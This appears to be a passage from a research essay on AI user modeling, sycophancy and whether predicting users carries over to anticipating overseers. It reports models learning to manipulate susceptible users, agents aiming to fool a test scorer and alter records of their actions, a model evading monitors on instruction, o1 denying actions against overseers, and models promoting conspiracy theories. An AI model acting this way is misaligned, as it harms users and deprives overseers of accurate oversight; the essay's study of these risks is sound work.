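Not everyone in therapy wants permission to keep drinking, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Before each conversation, the model received a short profile of the user, like one an assistant might keep in its memory. Profiles of susceptible users included traits such as following suggestions without question, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

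### How the model recognized susceptible users

A model can easily identify gullible users if their profiles describe them that way, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious clues in tests where half of the users were susceptible. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to treat the two groups differently faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that telling a model a user is gullible may at first make it more careful with that user.

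The color test shows that a model can target vulnerable users with any fact about them that predicts a good rating for a harmful answer, even without understanding why they are vulnerable. Keeping an assistant from reasoning about gullibility would therefore not prevent this targeting, because almost any other information about the user might work just as well.

In another test, the researchers removed the profiles and made the two groups' opening messages hard to tell apart. The model had difficulty distinguishing the groups when it could reply only once, but not when the conversation had a second turn. When the opening messages were identical and the model could distinguish users only by their later replies, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others.

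Weak clues like these would probably lead to less harm if susceptible users were rare. Suppose a remark is four times as common among susceptible users as among others. If half of all users are susceptible, someone who makes the remark has an 80% chance of being one of them. If only 2% are, the chance is about 8%:

(0.02 × 4) / (0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.08

With the ratings in the gambling example, encouraging a user raises the assistant's expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be one of the 2%. The remark would be enough evidence of that in the first case but not in the second, so the result with 2% of users depends partly on the explicit profiles. A real assistant could gather comparable evidence from a long conversation or a memory file it has added to for months.

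### Why averages hide the harm

Suppose that 98% of an assistant's replies to a susceptible 2% of users are harmful, and that it treats everyone else well. The share of all its replies that are harmful is 0.98 × 0.02, or just under 2%. An auditor who reads 50 conversations chosen at random, with one reply in each, will find nothing wrong 37% of the time:

(1 − 0.0196)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.37

The auditor would have to read about 150 conversations for a 95% chance of finding one harmful reply, and a single bad reply looks like an accident. An assistant that makes a random mistake in one reply out of 50, no matter who is asking, would produce the same audit results. But a susceptible user who asks for advice ten times can expect about ten harmful answers from the audited assistant, and will probably get none from the one that makes random mistakes.

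If the auditor could pick out the susceptible users and read 50 of their conversations, about 49 would contain a harmful reply. To pick them out, the auditor has to know what distinguishes them from other users. An auditor might sensibly guess gullibility, but few would think to sort users by favorite color.

Standard tests missed the problem in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Even models trained with only susceptible users often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When just 2% of users were susceptible, scores did not change at all. Such tests contain nothing that marks the user as someone the model has learned to exploit. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, which is harmful behavior that a particular cue sets off. An attacker normally plants a backdoor on purpose, but here ordinary training on ratings created one.

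### Attempts to train the behavior away

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up to three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

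The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model learned from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behavior, apparently from borderline replies that the filter let through.

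In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding an error counted as deception, but it still had trouble recognizing this gentler steering. Users would discover at the airport that a booking didn't exist, but if the assistant persuades them to stay home, they may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

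The researchers also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when that required misreading the user's situation. It almost never led to a better answer.

This is an early demonstration with small models from 2024. No real person rated anything, and the researchers acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They point to an experiment from the same period by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on the judgments of real human evaluators led models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. But a model can learn only tricks that work on most evaluators, because they usually reveal nothing about themselves to it, while users reveal much more in conversation.

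### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained using users' approval. The company withdrew the update after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. In its first post about the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

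OpenAI later said that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

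OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. In such trials, the company looks at ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. Flattery can improve all of these measures. In the gambling example, a trial would have shown a rise from 7.90 to 8.02, and the company would have counted it as progress. According to The Decoder, some experts at OpenAI were concerned about how the model communicated, but the company had no test for excessive friendliness and went ahead because the other results were good.

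OpenAI's account shows that ratings from real users can help push a widely used model toward telling people what they want to hear, but it doesn't show that the model singled anyone out. The flattery was apparently so widespread that the company learned of it within days. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so an update that flattered only a susceptible 2% would have affected 10 million people. That flattery would probably have lasted much longer, because most people who tried to reproduce it would have got a sensible answer.

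### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

If a model's sycophancy depends partly on what it knows about its user, giving it more information about the user should make it more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) with 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, giving them either no background, one student's conversations, or a memory profile made from those conversations. Another language model judged whether the advice was too agreeable, for example by not pointing out that the person asking had done something wrong.

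The memory profiles increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic with the full conversations but not significantly more so with a profile. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no significant change with either, so an assistant can have memory without becoming more sycophantic.

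Some of the increase in sycophancy didn't depend on knowing the user. Artificial conversations that didn't come from any participant made Llama 4 Scout 15% more sycophantic and Gemini 9% more. Presumably a long conversation of any kind can make some models more agreeable.

Another test in the study gives better evidence that a user model is involved. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political subjects, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Access to a student's conversations made a model's explanations more slanted toward that student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. In those cases, the ratings were roughly a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

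The way an assistant stores its memories also seems to matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with giving the model the earlier conversations, using questions with correct answers. Across five models, the memory systems led to more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. The researchers proposed keeping the assistant's side of the conversation as one remedy, which suggests what might go wrong. Suppose the beginner with the slow program says that her laptop is too old, and the assistant explains that it isn't. A memory system that looks only at her messages might record "thinks her laptop is too old" without the correction. The next time she asks about speed, the assistant would find her mistaken belief in its notes and nothing to contradict it.

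In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) found the opposite. They wrote ten fictional profiles and 30 requests for advice, and gave five models each request with and without a profile. All five models were less sycophantic with the profile. The share of sycophantic answers fell from 20.3% to 6.7% for DeepSeek V3 and from 7.3% to 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Litvak and Liu counted an answer as sycophantic if it supported the user's plan without raising critical missing information. An assistant with information about a user's past cancer can raise an objection it would otherwise miss. But the same information can make the assistant less likely to tell him that he treated his sister badly, which is closer to what Jain and colleagues measured. The fictional profiles also lacked weeks of friendly conversation for the models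 to imitate.

Memory caused a different problem in the experiment by Litvak and Liu. The models invented information in at most 1% of answers without a profile, but in 3.7% to 11.7% with one. They also identified missing information about the person less often. In one case, a 67-year-old man in remission from prostate cancer asked for a letter telling his doctor that he would refuse recommended vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer but wrote the letter. When its instructions also listed the kinds of information it might be missing about him, it held off on the letter and asked what his oncologist thought. Across the five models, adding this list to the profile reduced invented information to between 1.7% and 4.0% of answers.

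### Advertising inside the answer

Training a chatbot on user ratings can make it manipulative even if the company never wanted that. Advertising gives the company its own reason to influence users' choices, and the chatbot can mention a product in the same friendly tone it uses for everything else.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized product advertisements into its answers. They divided 179 people into three groups, which got no advertisements, unlabeled advertisements or labeled ones. Participants had difficulty noticing the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabeled advertisements more highly. Once the researchers told them about the advertising, participants called it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

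The experiment shows that people can prefer an answer and then object to it once they learn how the company produced it. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings given before users learned this would be training it to advertise covertly. The experiment doesn't show how much the personalization contributed, because no group saw advertisements chosen without information about the user.

Other research suggests that people often miss friendlier forms of influence. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral reply in each of eleven situations. They readily noticed commercial bias, invasions of privacy and false claims of authority, but often missed flattery and excessive politeness or took them for normal chatbot behavior. Some recognized the manipulation and still preferred it because it was comforting or convenient. The sample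 was small, but training an assistant on ratings from people like these could teach it to flatter users.

Providers differ in whether they sell advertising and in what their assistants can learn about users from other sources. Jain and colleagues note that Gemini can use a person's entire web search history as context, and that the Meta AI app adapts its answers using data from Facebook and Instagram. Such records may reveal what someone has been thinking of buying before they mention it to the assistant. A provider might use this information only to give better answers, but users can't tell whether it does from a promise about where advertisements appear.

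### What 1.5 million Claude conversations show

In early 2026, Anthropic published the largest study of these problems in ordinary use. It covers about 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The company looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. It calls this "disempowerment potential". The term is broader than manipulation because it includes cases in which a user willingly hands over a decision.

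About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that government agents were following the user. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was less than 1% for conversations about software, which lower the overall average because they made up around 40% of use. At the rates the paper found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

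Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, the share fell below average. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, since someone who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the assistant that confirmed it.

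This supports the assumption behind the experiment by Williams and colleagues, that some real users approve of answers that may harm them, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's training rewards such answers. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that developers use in training to score answers as people might. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers the preference model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why its scores didn't simply reflect what users like.

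The study also doesn't show that a user model caused any of these conversations. Severe potential was more common among users who seemed vulnerable, dependent on Claude or attached to it. Claude may have treated them differently, but vulnerable people may also ask different questions. Someone going through a breakup is more likely to ask whether an ex-partner is a narcissist, and an assistant that agreed with everybody would agree with her too. Anthropic emphasizes that users usually asked for these answers and rarely objected to them.

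The ratings came from Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, although more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what Claude remembered about someone or whether it treated that person differently over time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' habits had changed.

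An experiment could separate the effect of the user from the effect of the question. Researchers would put the same request, such as "Is my ex a narcissist?", after two different conversations that don't mention the ex, one suggesting that the user relies on the assistant for every decision and one suggesting that she often disagrees with it. If the assistant condemned the ex more often for the dependent user, its inferences about her must have changed its answer. Repeating the test before and after training on users' ratings would show whether the training caused this behavior. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that collect ratings could run the test on versions of their own models, using real users' approval instead of the simulated approval that Williams and colleagues had to rely on.

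## Does modeling users carry over to anticipating oversight?

Training on users' approval rewards an assistant for predicting which users will object to an answer. Overseers can also object, and they have more power to act on their objections. If skill at predicting users carries over to predicting overseers, every improvement in user modeling also makes AI systems somewhat harder to check. This is a major concern for people who want to keep powerful AI systems from having models of people.

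Suppose a coding agent changes a company's billing program overnight, and a programmer reviews its work in the morning. She knows the billing rules well but barely knows the database. She has time to read 200 of the 900 changed lines, and she mostly wants to know whether the program could charge a customer twice. If the agent correctly estimates her knowledge, attention and intentions, it can write her a good summary that puts the charging code first and explains the database terms. It can use the same estimates to predict that she will catch a wrong discount but probably miss a mistake in the database code.

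Predicting what an overseer will notice is a theory-of-mind problem, like predicting where Sally will look for her marble in the Sally-Anne false-belief test. A system that is good at modeling users may therefore also be good at modeling overseers.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two tasks differ. An assistant learns about a user from what she says and how she responds to its answers. An overseer may say nothing, read the record days later, or be a program. Helping a user also mostly requires knowing what she wants, while anticipating an overseer requires predicting what the overseer will do.

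*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small language model was relatively good at inferring what the other side in a negotiation wanted, but had the most trouble predicting what the other side would do next. The model negotiated better after training on examples in which GPT-5.2 inferred the other side's preferences, chose a move and anticipated the reply. But the model also learned from these examples which moves to choose, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better predictions.

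### What else deception takes

An accurate prediction of what the programmer will miss does no harm unless the agent acts on it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, sorts the abilities that deception requires into perceiving, planning and performing. Theory of mind is one of four perceiving abilities, along with self-knowledge, a working model of the world, and situational awareness (understanding one's own circumstances, such as whether one is in training or in use). Planning covers long-term planning, strategic reasoning and sticking to a goal, and performing covers persuasion and tool use.

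The billing agent would need most of these to hide a fault from its reviewer, and better user modeling would supply only part of what it needs. It would have to know that its code has a fault (self-knowledge) and that someone will review the code (situational awareness), keep to the plan through a night's work, and write a summary that misleads the reviewer.

According to the survey, which adapts a theory of why employees commit fraud, deception occurs only when a system has an incentive and a trigger as well as the ability. The incentive usually comes from the system's training, and the trigger is something in its surroundings, such as a gap in supervision. The programmer's blind spots would be useful to the agent if its training had rewarded code that passes review, but not if it had rewarded only code that works.

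That may overstate the ability required, because the survey also defines deception by its effects. A signal counts as deceptive if it gives someone a false belief and the resulting action benefits the system, whether or not the system intended this. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes would qualify, even though it can't model what birds believe. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) makes a similar comparison with animals and argues that a system can deceive strategically without any mental life beyond pursuing a goal. Keller and Eisenmann's theory of mind requirement applies to intentional deception.

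An AI system can get past an overseer without anticipating what the overseer will do. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the filter on the training data missed the gentler kinds of steering, and the assistant learned them. Nothing suggests that the assistant predicted what the filter would do. Training strengthened whatever behavior the filter let through, so keeping user models out of a system wouldn't prevent this.

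Modeling the overseer would make an agent more flexible. A harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deter only birds that avoid wasps. But an agent that could estimate a new reviewer's knowledge and attention could adapt to her on the first day, without any training on her decisions.

### What developers and evaluators have measured

Several recent reports describe AI systems that respond to oversight. A report is relevant to user modeling only if it shows that a system predicted what a person would think or do. Many show less than that, for example that a system made a prediction about an automated check or recognized text that looks like a test.

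Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can come from recognizing text alone. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge how well aligned a leading model was because the model too often remarked that it was being tested.

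The same paper tested probes on six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best probe for each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows at most that the models can recognize a test, not that they represent anything about the person giving it. The probes may even be detecting just the wording of test prompts, a doubt Garg also raised about probes for users' traits.

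Evidence about automated checks comes from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

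At least a fifth of the agents in these records showed a clear interest in altering the account of their actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not humans.

The agents' idea of the scorer was detailed but partly wrong. From a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check. They also didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, though a scorer with the full record could have read it. METR isn't sure why, and suggests that earlier training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading it. An agent thinking about people who might investigate later would have had reason to worry.

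Some agents did take others' circumstances into account when they looked for agents with little left to lose and pressed them to take risks that would help the group. This required estimating what someone else stood to gain or lose, but the targets were other AI agents, not overseers. All of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote about their motives, and the investigators had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

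OpenAI reported a different sign in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a more detailed definition of monitorability from OpenAI's system card (the technical report published with a model): the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehavior.

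OpenAI tests whether Astra can evade monitoring, both with and without an incentive to do so. When told to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. Because Astra was following an instruction, these tests measure its ability to evade monitors rather than its tendency to. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests of this kind. The findings concern the monitoring of written reasoning, so they don't show whether Astra can predict what a particular reviewer would notice.

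Astra's reasoning is also less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra may be anticipating a reader, or it may write down fewer of its steps because it is more capable. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. If Astra's misbehavior is harder to see, the monitors may have missed some of it. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within its authorized scope, so the improvement is probably at least partly real.

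There is much less evidence that models predict what their overseers think or do. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) describes an earlier test in which Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o1 a task and let it find out that someone meant to stop it. When evaluators later asked o1 about actions it had taken against its overseers, it tended to deny any knowledge of them. A denial is an attempt to change what someone believes, but o1 could have given the same denial to anyone, so it doesn't show that o1 had estimated what the evaluators already knew.

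The closest thing to evidence of this may be Transluce's finding that Claude behaved slightly differently with well-known people in AI, usually without mentioning who they were. Some of those people oversee AI systems, but the experiment didn't require Claude to predict what any of them would notice, and a one-point drop in stated confidence wouldn't help it hide anything.

### Abilities that improve together

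Newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so the same models can be best at modeling both users and overseers without one ability carrying over to the other. People sometimes treat this correlation as proof of carryover, but these models are also better at algebra, and that doesn't show that algebra helps a system anticipate its overseers.

Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which a burglar asks where the valuables are. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing him to the wrong room, while an older GPT-3 model couldn't manage even simple deceptions. Keller and Eisenmann say it is unclear whether the difference came from a larger model, more memorized text or newer training methods. Better theory of mind could also explain it, and comparing two such different models can't separate that explanation from the others.

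*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* has the same difficulty. In a simple game called matching pennies, models trained to reason before answering misrepresented their moves substantially more often than models without this training. But reasoning models usually get more training of every kind, so the paper calls for experiments that make controlled changes to the training data.

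Theory of mind doesn't always improve along with general ability. Aoshima and Akiyama asked open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI three levels of questions about stories. The easiest asked what a character knew, the next what the character felt or wanted, and the hardest what one character thought was in another's mind, sometimes when someone was hiding an awkward truth. Reading comprehension improved across the models, but theory of mind didn't improve to match. Training raw models to be assistants tended to worsen their answers to the hardest questions.

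Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that none of these models could yet scheme against their overseers. Questions about stories can't establish this, because a model can deceive without doing well on them. The result is more useful as a sign that researchers may be able to change a model's theory of mind without much effect on its other abilities.

### Telling overseers what they would want to know

An agent that can predict what its overseer will miss can also point it out to her. If the billing agent knows that its reviewer doesn't understand the database, it can put the riskiest database change at the top of its summary and explain what might go wrong. An agent with no idea what she knows would list all its changes and leave her to find any problems.

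Say there is one serious fault somewhere in the 900 changed lines. If the programmer picks her 200 lines at random, she has a 22% chance of reading the faulty one. Suppose an agent that understands her can direct her attention successfully four times out of five, and the rest of the time she reads at random. An honest agent raises her chance of reading the faulty line to about 84%:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.84

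A dishonest agent that steers her away from the fault just as successfully lowers her chance of finding it to about 4%. The honest agent adds 62 percentage points and the dishonest one removes only 18, because she was likely to miss the fault anyway. If she had time to read 700 lines, her unaided chance would be 78%, so the honest agent would add only 18 points and the dishonest one would remove 62. By this arithmetic, as oversight becomes more thorough, an honest agent's understanding of its overseer helps less and a dishonest agent's does more damage.

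*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes an experimental setup that includes both uses. An agent that represents another player's beliefs gives the clearest possible signals when the two cooperate and misleading ones when they compete. An agent that doesn't represent those beliefs acts directly on its own preferences, so it can't deceive. The researchers defined the conditions this way, so the setup illustrates both uses but doesn't show which one real systems would tend toward.

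To tell an overseer about a fault, an agent must also know what it did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out that a model can sincerely misdescribe its own actions. The paper's remedy is to train a model to answer any question about itself, rewarding answers that match what the assistant did. This worked better than existing oversight techniques and made the assistant easier to monitor. Outside models trained on the same data did substantially worse, so the model's access to its own internal activity seems to have helped.

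Self-knowledge is on the Peking University survey's list of abilities that support deception, but here it made oversight easier. The reward seems important because it depended on what the assistant had done, not on whether an overseer liked the answer. But the training taught the model about itself, not about its overseer, who still has to ask the right question. A programmer who knows little about databases may not think to ask about one. An agent that understood her could raise the subject itself, though nobody seems to have tested whether better user modeling makes agents volunteer more information.

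### How to test for transfer

The most direct test would train a model to understand users and then measure whether it had become better at predicting overseers. Psychologists have done something similar with children, and found that lessons about mental states led three-year-olds to lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* quotes the researchers, who argue that the children were applying what they had learned to a new problem rather than repeating memorized lessons.

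Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, tested whether the same thing happens with kind lies. They recruited 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who hadn't lied to spare the giver's feelings after getting a disappointing present. Over four weekly sessions, about half the children discussed stories about misunderstandings, bluffs and jokes, and the others discussed ones about physical events. Two weeks later, the first group was more likely to tell a polite lie about a disappointing present. The effect had faded after six months.

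Two reviews that Gao and colleagues cite found only a small association between theory of mind and lying in general. One of them found it about equally strong for kind and selfish lies. The children in the training experiments already understood their situation and had a reason to lie, but an AI system with better theory of mind might lack both.

The closest AI experiment found little transfer of any kind. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on sets of theory-of-mind questions. Its accuracy on one set rose from 27% to 91.5%. But on a set of stories left out of all the training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before training. If the training didn't help with new stories about what characters believe, it probably wouldn't have helped the model predict a real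 overseer.

Closer inspection suggests that the model had learned shortcuts. One set of questions asked what a character thinks, what a character thinks another thinks, and so on through four layers. After training on one to three layers, the model answered 73.3% of the one-layer questions correctly and 94.2% of the four-layer ones. A system that tracked beliefs should do worse on four layers than on one. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that systems can score up to 99% on some theory-of-mind tasks by using such shortcuts, especially when the questions are about beliefs rather than intentions.

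A better experiment would use a larger model and real people. Researchers would train one copy of the model to predict what learners misunderstand and to adapt explanations to them, using conversations that never mention reviewers, tests or monitors. A second copy would train for as long on the same conversations, but only on questions about the subject matter, like the children who discussed physical events. The researchers would then show both copies and the original model some work containing faults, and ask which faults a particular reviewer had noticed. They would ask the same about an automated monitor. The results might look like this (the percentages are invented):

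| Copy of the model | Predicts new learners | Predicts human reviewers | Predicts an automated monitor | Solves reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Trained on subject matter | 61% | 52% | 52% | 72% |
| Trained on learners | 72% | 59% | 53% | 72% |

The copy trained on learners is 11 points better at predicting new learners, and 7 points better at predicting reviewers, than the copy trained on subject matter. More than half of the gain carries over to human overseers, but almost none carries over to the automated monitor. The last column rules out better general reasoning as the explanation. Reliably detecting a 7-point difference would take about 800 predictions from each copy, and the researchers should repeat the training several times because two runs on the same data can differ.

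If the third column instead showed 52% for both trained copies, developers could improve user modeling without much worry that it would help systems anticipate the people who check them. If nearly the whole gain carried over, any training that made a tutor better at understanding students would also make a coding agent built on the same model better at understanding its reviewer.

A second stage would test what the copies do with their predictions. Each copy would do simulated programming tasks for a reviewer who can't read everything. The researchers would reward some copies for work that passes review and others for work that passes a later, independent check. They would count how many known faults each copy pointed out to the reviewer. If better user modeling led to fewer disclosures only in the copies rewarded for passing review, the danger would come from combining the ability with that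 reward. If disclosures fell in both groups, the case for withholding the ability would be much stronger.

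## Can the helpful use be kept and the harmful use prevented?

Language models learn theory of mind from human writing, so developers who wanted to withhold it would have to remove it after training. Other safeguards leave the ability in place. Some restrict what a model may say, what it stores about a user or what a company may do with it. Others help the user and outsiders see what the system has assumed about the user.

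### Cutting out theory of mind

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched 15 open models for the weights that theory of mind depends on. They estimated how much a tiny change to each weight would disturb a model's answers to false-belief questions. They selected the most sensitive weights, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary text, and set the remaining selected weights to an average value. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing at most 4 weights in every 100,000 lowered the average theory-of-mind score from 67% to 43%, while random changes had no such effect.

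The edit seems to have damaged the models' ability to read text, so it probably doesn't switch off theory of mind alone. The sensitive weights help a model keep track of where words are in a text. After the edit, models were worse at repeating a passage, and most also did worse on a broad test of general knowledge.

The individual scores also suggest that the edit did not simply remove the model's theory of mind. In one story, a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the character reads only the label. After the edit, a Llama model's score for saying what she believes rose from 87.5% to 96%. In another version, where she opens the bag and looks inside, its score fell from 41% to 17%. A model that had lost only its theory of mind should have trouble when a belief is false and do well when it matches reality, but this one improved on the false belief and got worse on the true one. In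 Jamba, a model that handles word positions differently, the researchers found no set of weights that significantly lowered the score when edited.

Even a more precise edit might damage a model's grasp of implied meaning. A guest who says "It's cold in here" beside an open window probably wants someone to close it, and understanding this requires estimating what she wants. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open models on theory of mind and on this kind of implied meaning. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted a model's grasp of implied meaning better than its general language scores did. Experiments on the models' internal activity gave suggestive evidence that the two abilities use some of the same mechanisms. If they do, an assistant without theory of mind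 would also miss hints, which make up much of what people type to assistants.

Nobody seems to have removed a general model's ability to infer what users know and intend while keeping the model useful. A developer can still train a narrow system on circuit layouts, without any data about people.

### Telling the model to be accurate

A company can instead restrict what the model says. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, as randomly assigned, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

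The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training. The second used the standard version, and the third told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence. Three of those four mostly followed their instructions:

| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
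|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive than arguing against it, but it more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

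GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect on belief by roughly two thirds when its task was to argue for a false theory, and left its effect about the same when its task was to argue against one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, GPT-4o didn't argue for it. Often it began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction, presumably because the best arguments for a false theory are often false too.

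GPT-5.2 behaved this way without the instruction. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the rest, so the people it was told to convince ended up believing it 14 points less. A developer can therefore build this restraint into a capable model, but developers don't always do so, as the other three models show.

Users are a poor check on any of this. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, and thought its arguments stronger. (A pooled analysis in the same paper has the ratings going the other way, which contradicts its abstract.)

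When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. But participants got this correction immediately and learned that the AI had misled them, which wouldn't happen with a real manipulator. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who said they would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by 9 points at most.

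Some people were much easier to persuade than others, and attitudes to AI were the best predictor. People who trusted AI more shifted further in either direction. Age, politics and religion were not reliable predictors. The usual demographic information would therefore do little to help an assistant identify persuadable users, but how someone talks to it might help a good deal.

### Misleading with true statements

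GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points under the accuracy instruction, and false claims don't seem to explain all of that increase. In each of the first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of promoting conversations rated most accurate. Belief rose in those too, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

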